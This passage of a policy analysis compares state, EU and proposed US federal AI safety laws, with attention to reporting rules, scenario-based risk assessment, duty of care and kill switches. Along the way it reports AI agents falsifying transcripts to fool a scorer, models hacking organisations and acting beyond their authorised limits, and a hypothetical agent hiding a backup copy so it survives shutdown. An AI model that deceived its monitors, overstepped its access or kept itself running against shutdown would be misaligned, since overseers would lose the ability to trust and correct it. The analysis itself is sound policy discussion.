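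The definition doesn't mention extinction but covers it, since any path to extinction would kill more than 50 people. Legislators can therefore vote for the same clause whether they believe Evan Hubinger's estimate or find it absurd. But the law's requirements are no stricter when the possible harm is eight billion deaths than when it is 51, which someone who shares Hubinger's fears would consider a serious defect.

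SB 53's findings state that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". As support, they cite testimony at legislative hearings and the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The findings also mention AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which the law makes compulsory, but they don't cite any developer's warning about extinction. New York kept the sentence about concern but dropped the three examples, though they still appear in its definition.

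In Illinois the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, technologies that governments made safer without banning them. The Daily Herald reports that he said the harms were not theoretical. AI has caused harm, but no recorded AI incident has come close to the 50 deaths specified in the bill.

### Who writes the rest of the story

The state laws leave the missing steps to the companies. A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for those capabilities, and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks. A developer has to follow its framework, but a framework that overlooks an important danger can still be legal.

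The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and how good its internal controls are. The audit would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but an auditor who thought the company was testing for the wrong thing would have no clear duty to report it.

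The EU code comes closest to what supporters of scenarios want. Before a company puts a model on the market, it has to complete these steps:

1. List the systemic risks that could come from the model, including those the code names.
2. Write "appropriate" scenarios for each of them.
3. Build a model of each risk on the basis of those scenarios.
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
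5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if it is.

Scenarios are already part of official AI policy in Europe, at least for companies that sign the code. The code doesn't specify how many scenarios a company must write or how detailed they should be, beyond the word "appropriate". Companies must also forecast when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now. The code directs them to use past incidents, near misses, expert interviews and trends in the technology as evidence. A company's public warnings have no role in the procedure, though the experts it interviews might include people who have given them.

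Steps 2 to 4 resemble dark speculation, except that one company both writes the scenarios and estimates their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues separated the two tasks to guard against exaggeration, but here understatement is more likely, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to write mild scenarios and give them low probabilities. The code also allows the company to give its estimate as a word, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

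The EU's AI Office receives the results. The experts who led the drafting worried that it lacked the staff to judge them. They complained that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI and working out what it meant for the office's work, and they recommended a foresight unit to do this. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, which would leave even fewer staff for each one.

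A company that declines to sign the code must still assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission said in a statement quoted by ASIS International that the AI Act itself requires this of providers, and gave chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of such risks.

### Two tests of the wording

The three state laws define "deploy" much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, as release to outsiders. That definition leaves out models used only inside a company, but separate rules for internal use close most of the gap. A company's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months.

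California would have learned something about Agent-3 from that. But three months is a long time in the story, because Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-4 is doing most of the research by September. A company can also propose a different reasonable schedule. New York has to agree to it, while California only requires the company to specify it in writing.

The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify under state reporting laws. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three laws cover the same four kinds of incident. The first three involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and no one has reported any of these from the attack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Agents did falsify some of their transcripts,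 but the law exempts deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and requires the deception to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exemption may not apply. But METR concluded that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this isn't subverting the company's monitoring. California's reporting requirement may therefore not have covered the best-known AI incident of 2026.

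SB 1047 would probably have covered some incidents in which nobody was hurt. It treated as reportable any case of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A drafter who had written out the events leading to a catastrophe, and asked when the state would first hear of them, might have kept a similar clause. The new rules mostly require companies to report accidents only after people have been hurt, so the state would learn little from the harmless incidents that might precede a large one. This is a milder form of the Lucretius problem, in which people prepare only for disasters as bad as those they have already seen.

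### A law with nothing behind it but a warning

Developers warn that AI could cause human extinction. If a law based on that warning contained only a ban on building AI that could do so, a company's lawyer could not tell whether the next model was legal. An inspector visiting the company would have nothing in particular to look for, and a judge would have to decide a question on which the experts disagree.

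People who think the warnings are enough can best defend that view by proposing a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Congress could prohibit anyone from training a model with more than, for example, 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors can check that roughly from a company's chips and electricity use, and the rule doesn't refer to any scenario. This works as a law, but somebody has to choose 10²⁷ over 10²⁶ and decide whether training is the right thing to measure. In *AI 2027*, much of the danger comes from running 200,000 copies of a finished model, which adds nothing to the computing power used to train it. A drafter would have to know about that case to write a limit that covers it.

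The other way to make the clause enforceable is to require developers to prove safety, as Stuart Russell proposes. They would then have to work out how a catastrophe could happen, as they do under the EU code, and the state would have to judge the quality of their analysis.

Existing laws give developers' statements some legal weight. All three states prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its own models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The ban covers reassurances as well as warnings, so a company whose tests had revealed a serious danger would risk a penalty if it told the public there was none. The effect is probably modest, because in New York and Illinois the largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

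Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, but a general warning would probably not qualify. The employee must work on the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". The protection covers reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon's warning was not specific in this sense, and he posted it on X. An employee who reported that a named model had access to the keys for its own backups would have a much better claim.

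### Congress in September 2026

Some members of Congress were asking for rules before Coxon resigned. On 10 August the office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic the first of two letters based on incidents. It concerned the three organisations that Anthropic's models had hacked, and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails "to prevent incidents like this one". Anthropic replied two weeks later. In the second letter, dated 2 September, Rep. Casar's office called the reply insufficient and said the company had withheld the logs and had not disclosed how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

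Rozen reported for Reuters that Coxon's post of 8 September drew a broader reaction than earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including from lawmakers who rarely take a strong position on AI. Common Dreams quotes Senator Sanders, who had already been calling for action, as saying that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". His proposed ban on superintelligence is the clearest case of a policy that relies on the warnings, but it would still need a definition of superintelligence that a developer could apply before building such a system.

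Two days after the post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a bill. Gold's sources thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) cites people close to the talks, who said the senators were discussing a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test products. The government might also be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026),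 IAPP expected the bill as early as the following week.

Asking developers for proof moves the burden towards them, though much less far than Russell would like, because they would have to prove only that their precautions were reasonable. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

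B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the loss it would prevent. The manual switches from the invented grid failure save $900 million a year if the failure has a rate of 1 in 100, and $90 million if the rate is 1 in 1,000. If they cost $200 million a year, a company that left them out would be careless at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

A duty of care requires an event, a loss and at least a rough probability, but a warning of extinction supplies only the event. If Congress doesn't specify the loss and the probability, judges will have to determine them case by case. Courts normally do this for car accidents, where they have thousands of earlier cases to compare, but the first case on an AI catastrophe might come after the harm the law was supposed to prevent.

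The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on which risks it covered, a federal duty whose content has not been agreed could displace the definitions that California, New York and Illinois have already written. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate to oppose weakening state laws in this way. The coalition wanted government standards and compulsory independent audits. It cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts, and concluded that the risks are "plausibly existential".

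President Trump said on 14 September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested he would not sign such a bill. Later that month he chose the voluntary White House accord with leading AI companies instead.

### What moved Washington

Coxon's resignation more likely sped up existing talks on the Senate bill than started them. Gold describes the bill as already "in-the-works" two days after Coxon resigned, and three senators from two parties rarely agree on the outline of a law that quickly. IAPP relays from Gold's sources that the resignation largely motivated the bill, but in its headline, IAPP attributes the bill to autonomous cyberattacks. IAPP also reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress to act, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away.

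The answer is unclear from the sponsors' own statements. Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and Thune of "more consequential threats" that Congress could deal with while staying ahead in the AI race. Neither sponsor mentioned a warning or an incident in the remarks Reuters quotes.

Rozen's comparison with earlier staff warnings is the best evidence that Coxon's post had an effect of its own. But he spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins, so lawmakers may have listened because they had just seen AI agents do something alarming. No legislature received the warning without the incidents, so nobody can separate their effects.

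The table shows the reasons on record for each proposal. A dash means that the accounts cited here give none.

| Proposal | What it would do | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's letters | Hold hearings, investigate Anthropic, set federal guardrails | Incidents |
| Sanders' ban | Prohibit superintelligence and pause AI development | Warnings |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's draft | Impose a duty of care, with government audits and perhaps a power to block models | Unspecified large risks, according to the sponsors; Coxon's warning, according to unnamed sources |
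| Coalition's letter | Set binding federal standards and keep state laws | Incidents and warnings |
| White House accord | Rely on voluntary controls and auditors | – |
| Hawley's call for liability | Make developers pay for damage | Incidents |
| Kokotajlo's limit | Cut the share of computing power spent on AI research to perhaps 10% | Incidents, a forecast and a scenario |

Only Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal relies openly on a scenario, and he is a scenario writer rather than a legislator. His proposal is also the one aimed most directly at AI systems that do AI research. The July attack gives little support for such a limit, so its defenders have to describe how automated research could advance faster than people can supervise it. They also have to define AI research, because a company could otherwise relabel some of it as safety testing, or cut real safety testing to meet the limit.

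Congress still had no consensus by December, the Associated Press reported. The "kill switch" sounds like the simplest of the ideas for the new Congress, and SB 1047 contains a draft of it. The bill would have required a developer, before training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether switching the model off might disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models "controlled by a developer". In the invented grid failure, the agent's spare copy sits among the power company's backups, on machines the developer doesn't control, so it would keep running after the developer carried out a shutdown. To cover that case, a legislator would have to extend the duty to companies that run AI on their own computers, or require developers to build models that stop when they lose contact with the developer. The second option would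 itself cause a blackout if the internet connection failed.
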